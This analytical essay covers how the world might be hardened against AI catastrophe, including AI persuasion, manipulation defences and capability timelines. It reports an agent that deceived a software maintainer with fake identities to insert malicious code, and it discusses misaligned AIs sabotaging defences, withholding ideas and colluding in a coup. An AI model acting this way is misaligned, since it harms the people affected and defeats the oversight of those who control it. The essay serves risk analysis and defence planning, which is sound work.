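Robots could also be used as weapons. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update might be enough to turn millions of robots into AI-enabled attackers. The CrowdStrike outage shows that one update can reach millions of machines at once, although making robots do something useful to an attacker is much harder than making computers crash. RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

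Dependence on infrastructure offers little protection in several other cases:

- A person who uses AI as a weapon may not care whether it survives. A terrorist group could lose its computers in a blackout and still consider the attack a success.
- A misaligned AI may be indifferent to its own survival. It might have a goal that it can complete before its power fails, or expect to be deleted anyway.
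- The harm may continue without the AI. A disease goes on spreading after the computers that helped to design it have stopped.
- The damage may be somewhere else. An AI running in Norway loses nothing when the lights go out in Spain.
- The AI may misjudge its own needs. If it wrongly believed that it could manage without people, it might attack anyway, and its later failure would not help the people it had killed.

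An AI's dependence on people to keep it running protects much better against extinction or permanent rule by an AI than against the deaths of ten million people. To rule the world, an AI must keep running for years, and to kill the last isolated survivors, it must keep running after society has collapsed. An attack that kills ten million people might require the AI to run for only a few weeks.

It also wouldn't make sense to keep infrastructure fragile to restrain AI, because that would make attacks easier for anyone whose plans don't depend on the AI surviving. A government can instead strengthen infrastructure selectively, by giving hospitals and water companies backup power and keeping enough trained people to run them by hand, while making sure that people can cut off a data centre's power supply. This would be harder if hospitals came to rely on an AI in that data centre, because switching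 it off would endanger patients.

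## Institutions and persuasion

Cutting off a data centre's power requires someone willing to do it, and an AI might talk that person out of it. People can also set aside most other technical defences. An engineer can connect an isolated control system to the internet, a supplier's employee can approve a suspicious DNA order, and voters can elect a government that stops paying for cleaner air.

Persuasion could therefore make many routes easier at once. Suppose that completing step $s$ by technical means requires a capability of $d_s(w)$, and that persuading someone to do it or allow it requires $m_s(w)$. An AI needs only the easier of the two, so the danger threshold becomes

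$$T(w) = \min_r \max_{s \in r} \min\big(d_s(w),\, m_s(w)\big).$$

Suppose the hardest steps on three routes to catastrophe are breaking into a power grid, which takes an AI with a capability score of 80, getting dangerous DNA past a supplier (85) and taking over a data centre (90). Every other step takes 50 or less, so the threshold for catastrophe is 80. If an AI that scores 55 can persuade the person in charge of each hard step, all three routes fall to 55, and better software at the power company makes no difference. But if training and office rules raised the score needed for persuasion to 75, all three routes would rise to 75, which no single technical repair could achieve.

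An AI can't accomplish some steps toward a catastrophe by persuading people. A minister can't order a virus to spread, and an engineer in a control room can't disable a safety device that only a technician on site can reach.

### Debaters, canvassers and a pound

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who argue competitively or professionally. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

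All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
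|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

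The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

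In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders on opinions, or of either the AI or the humans on donations.

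### From a donor to an official

The donations show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. But the participants broke no rule, were accountable to nobody and risked at most a pound. If an AI asked an official for access to a restricted network, the official could lose their career by granting it, would have colleagues to consult, and would probably be bound by a written rule against granting it.

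We can't infer how well an AI can get people to act from how well it changes their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money, but saw no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behaviour. An AI that persuades an official to agree with it on energy policy may be no more likely to get that official's password.

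In other ways an official may be an easier target. The participants had short conversations with a stranger, whereas an AI working in a ministry might talk to the same official every day for a year. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The experiments also measured average effects, but an attacker can look for the official who is easiest to persuade. It seems that AI can now argue a case in writing better than most professionals, but that its ability to get officials to break rules is still largely unmeasured.

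Voters are more like the participants, since they don't have to justify their votes to anyone. But if an AI had such a conversation with one voter in ten, the shift in average opinion ten months later would be only about 0.2 points, and rival campaigns could use AI too. Persuading the few people who control access looks like the more serious danger.

### One maintainer's refusal

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had access to the live internet. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, in July 2026, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

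Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had made deception more likely by switching off safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task as intended. But agents went out of bounds in other runs too, even when they had the instructions they needed. Experts drew different lessons in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that people had asked a system to hack and it had done so. She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that models from several companies now behave this way despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

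One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence about how often such attempts would fail. Even if nine in ten maintainers would approve the code, a single attempt would be refused one time in ten. An attacker can also try many projects. If each of 100 maintainers had a 2 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one did would be 87 per cent.

A failed attempt to persuade someone leaves a witness who can warn others, unlike a failed attempt to exploit a security flaw. If about 100 maintainers refused an attacker and one in ten of them told others, that would produce about ten warnings.

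The refusal is better evidence for the procedure. The agent could not get its code accepted without persuading someone, and ordinary caution about a stranger's code was enough to stop it. But AISI cautions that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Blocking a manipulation

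An AI must usually complete four steps to manipulate an official into granting access, and different defences interrupt different steps. The AI must reach the official, seem trustworthy, make a convincing case, and get the official to act before anyone objects.

Identity verification stops an attacker from using someone else's authority. In 2025 an impostor used AI to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor (Fortune, 2025). The authorities suspected that the impostor wanted access to information or accounts, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The FBI later warned that impostors had been posing as senior officials since 2023 and had also targeted officials' relatives and acquaintances (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S.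 Officials*, 2025).

Telling people to listen more carefully won't protect them from AI impersonation. Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* notes that even experienced professionals can struggle to recognize synthetic messages. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. A ministry can instead have staff call back on a known number, or accept instructions only with a cryptographic signature.

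These checks take minutes, which may matter in an emergency. Their greater drawback is that they reduce openness, because a whistleblower may be afraid to give a name and many software volunteers are known only by pseudonyms. Verification also doesn't protect against an AI that is open about its identity.

Buterin's main proposal, aimed at the case where an AI convinces people, is to give people an AI on their own device that checks incoming messages for them. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly less capable analyser. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app, as an early example, and thinks protection from scams could create a market for more. Such an assistant would have to read its owner's private messages, and it would slow people down whenever it flagged an honest one. It would also have to be loyal to its owner, and ensuring that is a separate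 problem.

Early tests suggest that such help could work, but only partly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked about politics with an AI instructed to change their minds. A short warning that such systems can be set up to persuade, and may present facts selectively, reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warning did not noticeably lower trust in AI generally, but Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether it also made people resist good advice. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

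*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant closer to Buterin's. A separate AI watched 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or steered them towards particular products. People followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without help, and 53.7 per cent when they got a brief alert at the moment of manipulation. Three other versions, which briefed people beforehand or made them write a response, had no statistically significant effect.

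Most participants never flagged a manipulative message, even in the group that resisted more. An official might therefore benefit from an assistant without learning to spot manipulation, and would be no better prepared when the assistant missed it. Participants still followed more than half of the bad advice, so the alert would be a poor last defence for something as important as a power grid.

Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools quickly would be very difficult. He suggests starting with the people who make important decisions directly, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies, and says that many of them already consult several AIs. This is much more practical, but an attacker will look for someone who has access and no assistant, and such people are hard to list in advance. A list of decision-makers would not have included the cleaner with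 the burglar's key, and it might not include the maintainer of a small software project.

Independent advice addresses the same step by ensuring that the official hears more than one case. Buterin wants a less monolithic information system for similar reasons. An official could ask an AI from another company, or a colleague who hasn't spoken to the first AI, to argue the other side. This takes time and often produces disagreement that someone has to settle. It fails if the advisers aren't really independent, for example because two products use the same underlying model.

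In the experiments with debaters, the AI lost its advantage when it had to write briefly and slowly, so a cheaper measure would be for an office to limit any request for access to one page and give staff a day to check its claims. A page from an AI might still be as persuasive as one from a champion debater, and the limit would sometimes exclude information the official needed.

A two-person rule prevents an official who has been persuaded by an AI from taking the last step alone. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of two officials independently, it has a 1 per cent chance of persuading both. But if the second official approves 60 per cent of whatever the first has signed, the chance that both approve is 6 per cent. To keep the chance low, the second official has to check the request separately, which takes longer and means paying two qualified people to be available at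 all hours.

Requiring two people to approve an action can also backfire, because either of them can block it. If switching off an AI takes two people, the AI would have to persuade only one of them to prevent it. An institution could require two signatures to grant access and only one to withdraw it, though this would cause a few needless shutdowns.

### Trust without manipulation

These defences may not matter if people give an AI power simply because it is useful. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company but in practice runs it, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In another scenario, developers release an AI themselves because they are confident in its values. Companies may also grant AIs wide permissions because their competitors do.

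People often have good reason to trust AI advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment on AI advice with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Most of the experts surveyed expected the AI to push people further towards what they already favoured. On average it did the opposite, because the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. An official who relies on such an adviser may make better decisions than one who refuses to.

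The defences above do very little against this kind of trust. The AI is who it claims to be, and a personal assistant that checks its messages finds nothing wrong. The second signatory has seen the same excellent record and agrees. The AI in Sotala's company only needs to be competent at its job, not especially persuasive, so its usefulness can lower the danger threshold even where people are hard to manipulate.

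A good record is weak evidence that an AI can be trusted on a decision that would give it more power, because a misaligned AI could behave well until then. The trials Narayanan and Kapoor rely on have the same weakness. A trusted AI adviser could also do a lot of damage quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment with 108 people in which half an hour with an AI that was trying to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points.

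An institution can attach conditions to trust that people give an AI openly, which is an advantage over trust that the AI wins by deception. The institution can decide in advance what no AI may control, however good its record. It can make permissions expire unless people outside the team that benefits renew them, and it can keep staff who make some of the decisions without the AI. These measures cost money and mean losing some good advice. As with other limits on what an AI can reach, the institution gives up more as the AI improves.

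Employees would also need to feel able to disagree with an AI adviser. A manager who overrules an adviser with a perfect record will have to explain herself if things go badly, but nobody is likely to blame her for following its advice. An institution that wanted its staff to disagree when they saw reason to would have to protect those who did so and turned out to be wrong.

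## Whether defenders will have AI they can trust

Most plans for quickly hardening the world rely on AI to do much of the work. Buterin expects AI to find software flaws, develop medicines and check people's messages for manipulation. But a misaligned AI might build these defences badly on purpose.

Kokotajlo (2025) made this objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where he reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with his own comments. AI risk researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden argued with him in the replies, and all three conceded some points.

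### When the builders are misaligned

Buterin's argument relies on the second-strongest AI to protect buildings while the strongest covers the land with factories. Kokotajlo doubts that this second AI would be on humanity's side. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, the leading American company, wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. Kokotajlo imagines that OpenBrain then absorbs, joins with or crushes its competitors. The leading Chinese company has raced just as hard, so its AI is misaligned too. American officials who wanted a second opinion on OpenBrain's advice would have only the Chinese AI to ask, and he thinks they would be right not to trust it.

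Demski pointed out in the same discussion that AIs would build all the defences in this world, so they could leave out or botch any that would stop a takeover. A commenter called Viliam gave the example of an AI that invents a deadly virus and then supplies air filters that stop every virus except that one.

People could guard against some sabotage of this kind. An ordinary filter traps particles mechanically, and an engineer can measure how many get through using equipment that no AI designed. It would be much harder to check the wearable device that Buterin imagines for 2030, which would make medicines and inject them as needed. The objection is therefore weaker against his simplest proposals than against his most advanced ones.

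Demski expects all AI companies to train their AIs with similar methods and data. If those methods failed to make one company's AI trustworthy, they would probably fail for the others too, so having more companies might not make defenders much more likely to have an AI they can trust.

### Whether anyone would notice an omission

Davidson replied that an AI might not be able to withhold ideas for defences without being detected. He supposes that OpenBrain's staff want good defences because they don't want to die. They ask an AI for the 50 most promising ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts think of an excellent idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence that the AI is withholding ideas, and the company can train it to stop. Davidson hopes that this training would also make the AI more honest in other work.

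Kokotajlo answered that the AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. He compared this to how the public treats OpenAI. He said that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, they would be inventing better ways to govern their company and lobbying to make them compulsory. He thinks they aren't doing this, but that few people see their inaction as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they obviously should be doing it. Similarly, he expects some of OpenBrain's employees to decide that the AI is hostile, but too few to get it shut down.

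A missed idea is stronger evidence that an AI is misaligned if an honest AI would rarely miss one. Suppose the staff think there is a 20 per cent chance that their AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would miss one of the experts' best ideas 90 per cent of the time. If an honest AI would miss one 60 per cent of the time, because there are hundreds of reasonable ideas, a miss should raise their estimate only to 27 per cent. If an honest AI would miss one only 5 per cent of the time, a miss should raise their estimate to 82 per cent.

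Kokotajlo's answer is therefore strong where experts disagree about which defences matter, but weaker where they have already agreed on a short list. Drawing up that list before anyone has to rely on a very capable AI would make Davidson's test more useful. The training could still backfire, since the AI might learn to leave out only the ideas that experts would also miss. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't put in this much effort, and that it was unclear how much it would help.

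Finnveden thought the outcome would depend on how many people at the company supported the effort. He said a few non-profits could do little to change OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together could do a lot. If all of OpenBrain's staff wanted good defences, their influence over their AI would be more like the government's over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded this. He had been imagining that the company's leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were worried.

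The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the leaders would trust an AI that didn't deserve it. Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, thought that finding a way to test an AI for misalignment mattered more than people being able to build an aligned one themselves. Misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering such a test. He expected a superintelligence to manage this, but thought that having to do so might significantly constrain AIs only somewhat better than humans.

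### Whether AIs would side with each other

A government could avoid depending on one AI by buying from several companies. Finnveden suggested that different military units might run different AIs. But he warned that if all the AIs were misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

Davidson asked why AIs planning a coup would side with each other instead of with people. A single AI that informed on the rest could expose the whole plot, and people could offer it a reward. He thought people would have an advantage in making such offers, because they have courts and laws they are committed to upholding. The AIs would be lying and breaking the law, so they would have little reason to trust each other's promises.

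A simple model shows what an informer would have to consider. Suppose $n$ AIs plan to share the world's resources equally after a coup that has a chance $p$ of succeeding. People offer one of them a share $x$ for informing, and it thinks there is a chance $q$ that they will pay. If it simply wants as much as possible, it should inform when

$$qx > \frac{p}{n}.$$

With three AIs and a 90 per cent chance of success, joining the coup is worth an expected 30 per cent of all resources to each AI. An offer of 10 per cent that people have an even chance of honouring is worth only 5 per cent, so the AI would stay in the plot. But an AI that was almost as happy with a small share as with a large one would mainly compare the chance that people keep their promise with the chance that the coup succeeds, so a modest but very reliable offer could be enough to persuade it to leave.

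Finnveden accepted that small payments might work on such an AI and that AIs wouldn't necessarily cooperate with each other. He favoured offering deals, but worried mainly about AIs that wanted very large amounts of resources. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make a large, credible offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, whereas people might not.

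People would also have to judge whether an informer was telling the truth. Finnveden thought they probably couldn't do this beyond some level of AI capability, and Davidson found this plausible. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people could never enforce or verify a deal with a superintelligence, because any tool it gave them for checking would be a trick.

### What a six-month lead is worth

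Even if one company built a trustworthy AI, a rival's misaligned AI might be ahead of it. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a friendly superintelligence could prepare defences in time against any particular attack, such as an engineered disease. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome, partly because the more advanced AI might find an attack that the other had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI progress was at its fastest, but he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months.

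Davidson thought six months would be fine, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build and a takeover would be similarly slow.

Who is right depends on the type of attack and the type of defence. Suppose the trustworthy AI is $L$ months behind, its defence takes $D$ months to put in place, and the leading AI needs $A$ months to carry out its attack. If both start as soon as they are capable enough, the defence is ready in time only if

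$$L + D < A.$$

If an attack requires three years of building robots, a rival that is six months behind would still have time to spend a year preparing. If the attack is a disease that takes three months to make and release, and the defence is air filters that take a year to fit, the filters would come too late even if the rival were not behind. How far behind the rival is matters most for defences that people can install quickly. If a software repair takes one month to install everywhere and the attack takes two, the rival would be in time if it were three weeks behind, but not if it were six months behind.

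Davidson's point about infrastructure therefore works against a slow takeover, but it also applies to what defenders need to build. The safest defences are the ones people have already installed. Less advanced AI, or people working without AI, could start building many defences before AI is capable enough to make the attack possible.

Kokotajlo also distinguished between surviving a first strike and winning the war. He accepted that Buterin's defences could stop an AI from killing everyone at once, and he thought real events would be messier than his scenario. But he argued that France could have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

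### How far behind other AIs are

The gap between leading AIs and open-weight models is one rough measure of how long a trailing AI takes to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and measures how long open-weight models take to match the leading models on it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, measures the lag in hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different general index. AISI's hacking tests give a fourth estimate.

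| Source | What it measured | How far behind the best open-weight model was |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 months, or 6 for the best American one |

These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the older leading model is no longer clearly better. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the average lag grows from four months to six. The lag also grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka ranks first among open-weight models, was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights and 93 days behind a month later.

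The true gap may well be larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. But AISI's estimate may be slightly too high, because its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

A defender may also be unable to run the best open-weight model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Kimi K3, one such model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialized chips. Models that fit on a single server score noticeably lower. A hospital could rent access to the model, but would then depend on the company running it.

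However, the second-best AI doesn't have to be open-weight. In Epoch's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152. If one of those three companies had a misaligned AI and another didn't, defenders using the other's AI would have been only slightly behind. But none of these tests measures whether an AI is trustworthy.

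The same lag in months also matters more when AI improves faster. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but that each month now counted for more. If AI sped up AI research tenfold, six months would contain five years of progress at the old rate. We can therefore infer little from the gaps measured in 2026 about how far ahead a leader would be in the period that worries Kokotajlo.

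### Trustworthy AIs that cannot act

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that defenders might fail even with a capable AI that deserved their trust. According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, good AIs could lose because attacking is easier than defending, because people don't trust them enough, or because they lack resources. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

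The law could also hold back a defensive AI, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains. Suppose a defensive AI finds that a hostile one is hiding copies of itself on servers abroad. A private security company running the defensive AI may have few legal options outside its clients' own computers. A police force can act only after someone breaks a law, and only in its own territory. An army can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as an act of war. A hostile AI can ignore these legal limits, hack into any server it can reach, and spend stolen money on human helpers.

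Defenders have their own advantages, which may include public credibility, legal access to money and staff, and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could also give defensive AIs more freedom, including the legal right to break into other people's computers. But if people wrongly trusted one of these AIs, a misaligned AI would have that right.

Trust creates a similar dilemma. A good AI might advise a government to shut down a popular service at once, for reasons that no official could check before the attack began. Officials who had learned to be suspicious of AI would probably refuse. Lifland wanted a reliable way to tell good AIs from bad ones. It would help with the excessive suspicion in Byrnes's argument and also with Kokotajlo's scenario, in which people trust a bad AI too much.

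Byrnes thought that only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence, or relying on friendly AIs that would not let people correct them. If such an AI turned out to be less friendly than people thought, they would have no remedy. He considered these measures unlikely.

### Whether wider access to AI protects people

If defences depend on AI, the danger threshold depends on the best AI that defenders can use and trust, as well as on locks and filters. Suppose a leading AI needs a capability score of 95 to cause a catastrophe when defenders have a trustworthy AI that scores 85. If a merger removed that defensive AI and left defenders with one that scored 40, the threshold might fall to 70, even with every lock and filter still in place.

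Buterin favours wide access to AI for much the same reason. Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right about defence, and shared his worry about plans to build a single dominant AI. Davidson saw a reason to oppose merging AI companies into one project. But Kokotajlo still thought the most powerful AIs had to be aligned, and he would rather see international coordination on developing them than a balance between rivals.

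Wider access also helps people who want to do harm. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model or monitor everyone who uses it. The Decoder reports that when the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. So publishing a model could mean that a misaligned leading AI must be more capable to cause catastrophe, while also making an attack easier for a terrorist group.

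Open-weight models may also be less independent of the leading ones than they seem. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3's developer trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude. If hidden flaws can pass from one model to another through such training, a defender who used Kimi K3 to check Claude's work might miss the same things Claude missed.

Companies can give defenders access to a powerful model without publishing its weights, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. For models whose main danger is misuse, this seems better than publishing the weights. But defenders could lose that access if the company changed its mind, and they would have no independent check on the company's own AI. Those drawbacks would matter much more if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, because its AI would then most need checking.

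## Whether hardening can keep pace with AI

Hardening protects people only until AI becomes capable enough to cause catastrophe despite it. Defenders therefore need to know how long an improvement will last and whether they can finish the next one in that time.

### How long a higher threshold lasts

One rough measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for them. Suppose a model can manage tasks of $L$ hours today, this length doubles every $T$ months, and the easiest route to a catastrophe would take a person $H$ hours. The AI will be able to complete the route after

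$$T\log_2\frac{H}{L}$$

months. If hardening makes the route $k$ times as long, the wait grows by

$$\text{delay} = T\log_2 k.$$

The delay depends only on how fast AI improves and how much longer the route becomes. If the doubling time $T$ is 4 months and hardening makes the route 8 times longer ($k = 8$), the delay is 12 months, because the AI needs three more doublings. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured $k$ for a real route to catastrophe.

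Estimates of the doubling time $T$ vary. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete with 50% reliability had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, AI would catch up with eightfold hardening in about 9 months.

AISI measures hacking tasks separately. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the doubling time for some of them at about eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

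| Doubling time | Delay if the route becomes 2 times as long | 8 times as long | 64 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 8 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 4.7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 4 months (illustration) | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 89 days (METR, January 2026) | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |

AISI's November estimate implied that eightfold hardening would last two years. Three months later, the same calculation gave 14 months, even though defences had not weakened.

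The delay is also shorter if another route is nearly as easy. If the next easiest route is only twice as long as the first, making the first eight times as long gains one doubling (4 months in the illustration) instead of three doublings.

Hardening also protects for less time if defenders finish it late. Suppose AI will be able to complete the unhardened route in 6 months, but eightfold hardening takes 10 months to put in place. The world is exposed from month 6 to month 10, and then protected until month 18. If the work took more than 18 months, AI would already be able to complete the hardened route by the time defenders finished.

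To keep up indefinitely, defenders would have to keep making the route longer. If they double its length every $D$ months, starting now, and AI improves faster than that, AI reaches the route after

$$\frac{\log_2(H/L)}{1/T-1/D}$$

months. Suppose the route is eight times too long for today's AI, and $T$ is 4 months. With no hardening, AI gets there in 12 months. If defenders double the length every 12 months, it takes 18 months, and if they double it every 6 months, it takes 36. They stay ahead permanently only if they can double it at least every 4 months. Steady work that is slower than AI progress can therefore still gain a lot of time, particularly when it is only a little slower.

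### Forecasts that were too low

AISI has repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest test network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but AI still improved faster than it predicted, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

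In December 2026, AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow, The Jakarta Post reported. Attacks are also becoming cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security, and GPT-6.2 Astra cut both figures by more than 60 per cent.

In one small example, Zero Energy, five months of specialist work held off one generation of OpenAI's models but not the next. A real company's defences might have lasted longer, because it could have added a security team and the latest updates. But planners should probably treat recent doubling times as optimistic, since AISI's errors so far have all underestimated the speed of progress. Britain's NCSC now advises organizations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

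### What task length leaves out

The delay formula is useful for comparing speeds, but task length is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. AISI calls these measurements "inexact predictors of performance" because AI struggles with some tasks that take people little time, and easily completes others that people find hard. AISI still uses them because they give some idea of how much a model can do on its own and how that changes over time.

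A task's length is a poor measure of its danger. Translating a long novel takes a person months but is harmless. Persuading an official to approve one request might take ten minutes, and an AI that could do it reliably might need no other skill to get into a power company's network. An AI's access to machines can also change overnight while the length of task it can complete stays the same.

Many forms of hardening don't make an attack take longer. An air-cleaning system in a school doesn't make a virus slower to produce, but it reduces the number of people the virus infects. Requiring a second official to sign a request might add five minutes for an AI that can persuade both officials and stop one that can't. Neither measure has an obvious value of $k$.

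METR's 89-day figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time. An attacker who can try a thousand times may need a much lower success rate, while a misaligned AI that people would shut down after its first failure may need a much higher one.

The measurements also become unreliable for long tasks, which may matter most because a route to catastrophe could well require weeks of work. METR warns against relying on values above 16 hours with its current set of tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that are long enough for it to fail often. If a model completes nearly everything it is given, the result could be 20 hours or 200, depending on a few tasks or on assumptions about tasks nobody has tried. Longer tasks would help, but researchers would have to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

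### How fast defenders move

Some defences have improved quickly. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October 2026 that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time the British government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Government staff had also used leading AI models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, and then repaired those flaws. This is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for flaws, at least in an organization with people to repair them.

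Rules take longer to put in place. The replacement for the American policy on DNA screening will take full effect 29 months after the president ordered it. Anything that doubles every 4 months grows about 150-fold in that time. In the same October speech, Narayan promised a national cyber action plan "soon". He also promised that the government would amend a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control of AI, but Parliament still had to pass the bill.

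Defenders can also lose weeks before they learn that anything is wrong. In a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the unauthorized access happened in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government heard only on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access. Unlike installing repairs faster, prompt reporting would have shortened this delay. It is also much cheaper than replacing old software. The planned British amendments include the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

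It is hard to know how prepared most organizations are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how ready their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their answers differed widely between regions. But the survey covered only about seven people per country on average, and their impressions may be a poor guide to how a power company would cope with an attack.

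The slowest organization may also hold back the others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly afterward, but flights were still late because problems on the roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Likewise, a hospital that had repaired all its own systems could be unable to operate normally if its electricity supplier hadn't repaired its systems too.

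### Whether society prepares in advance

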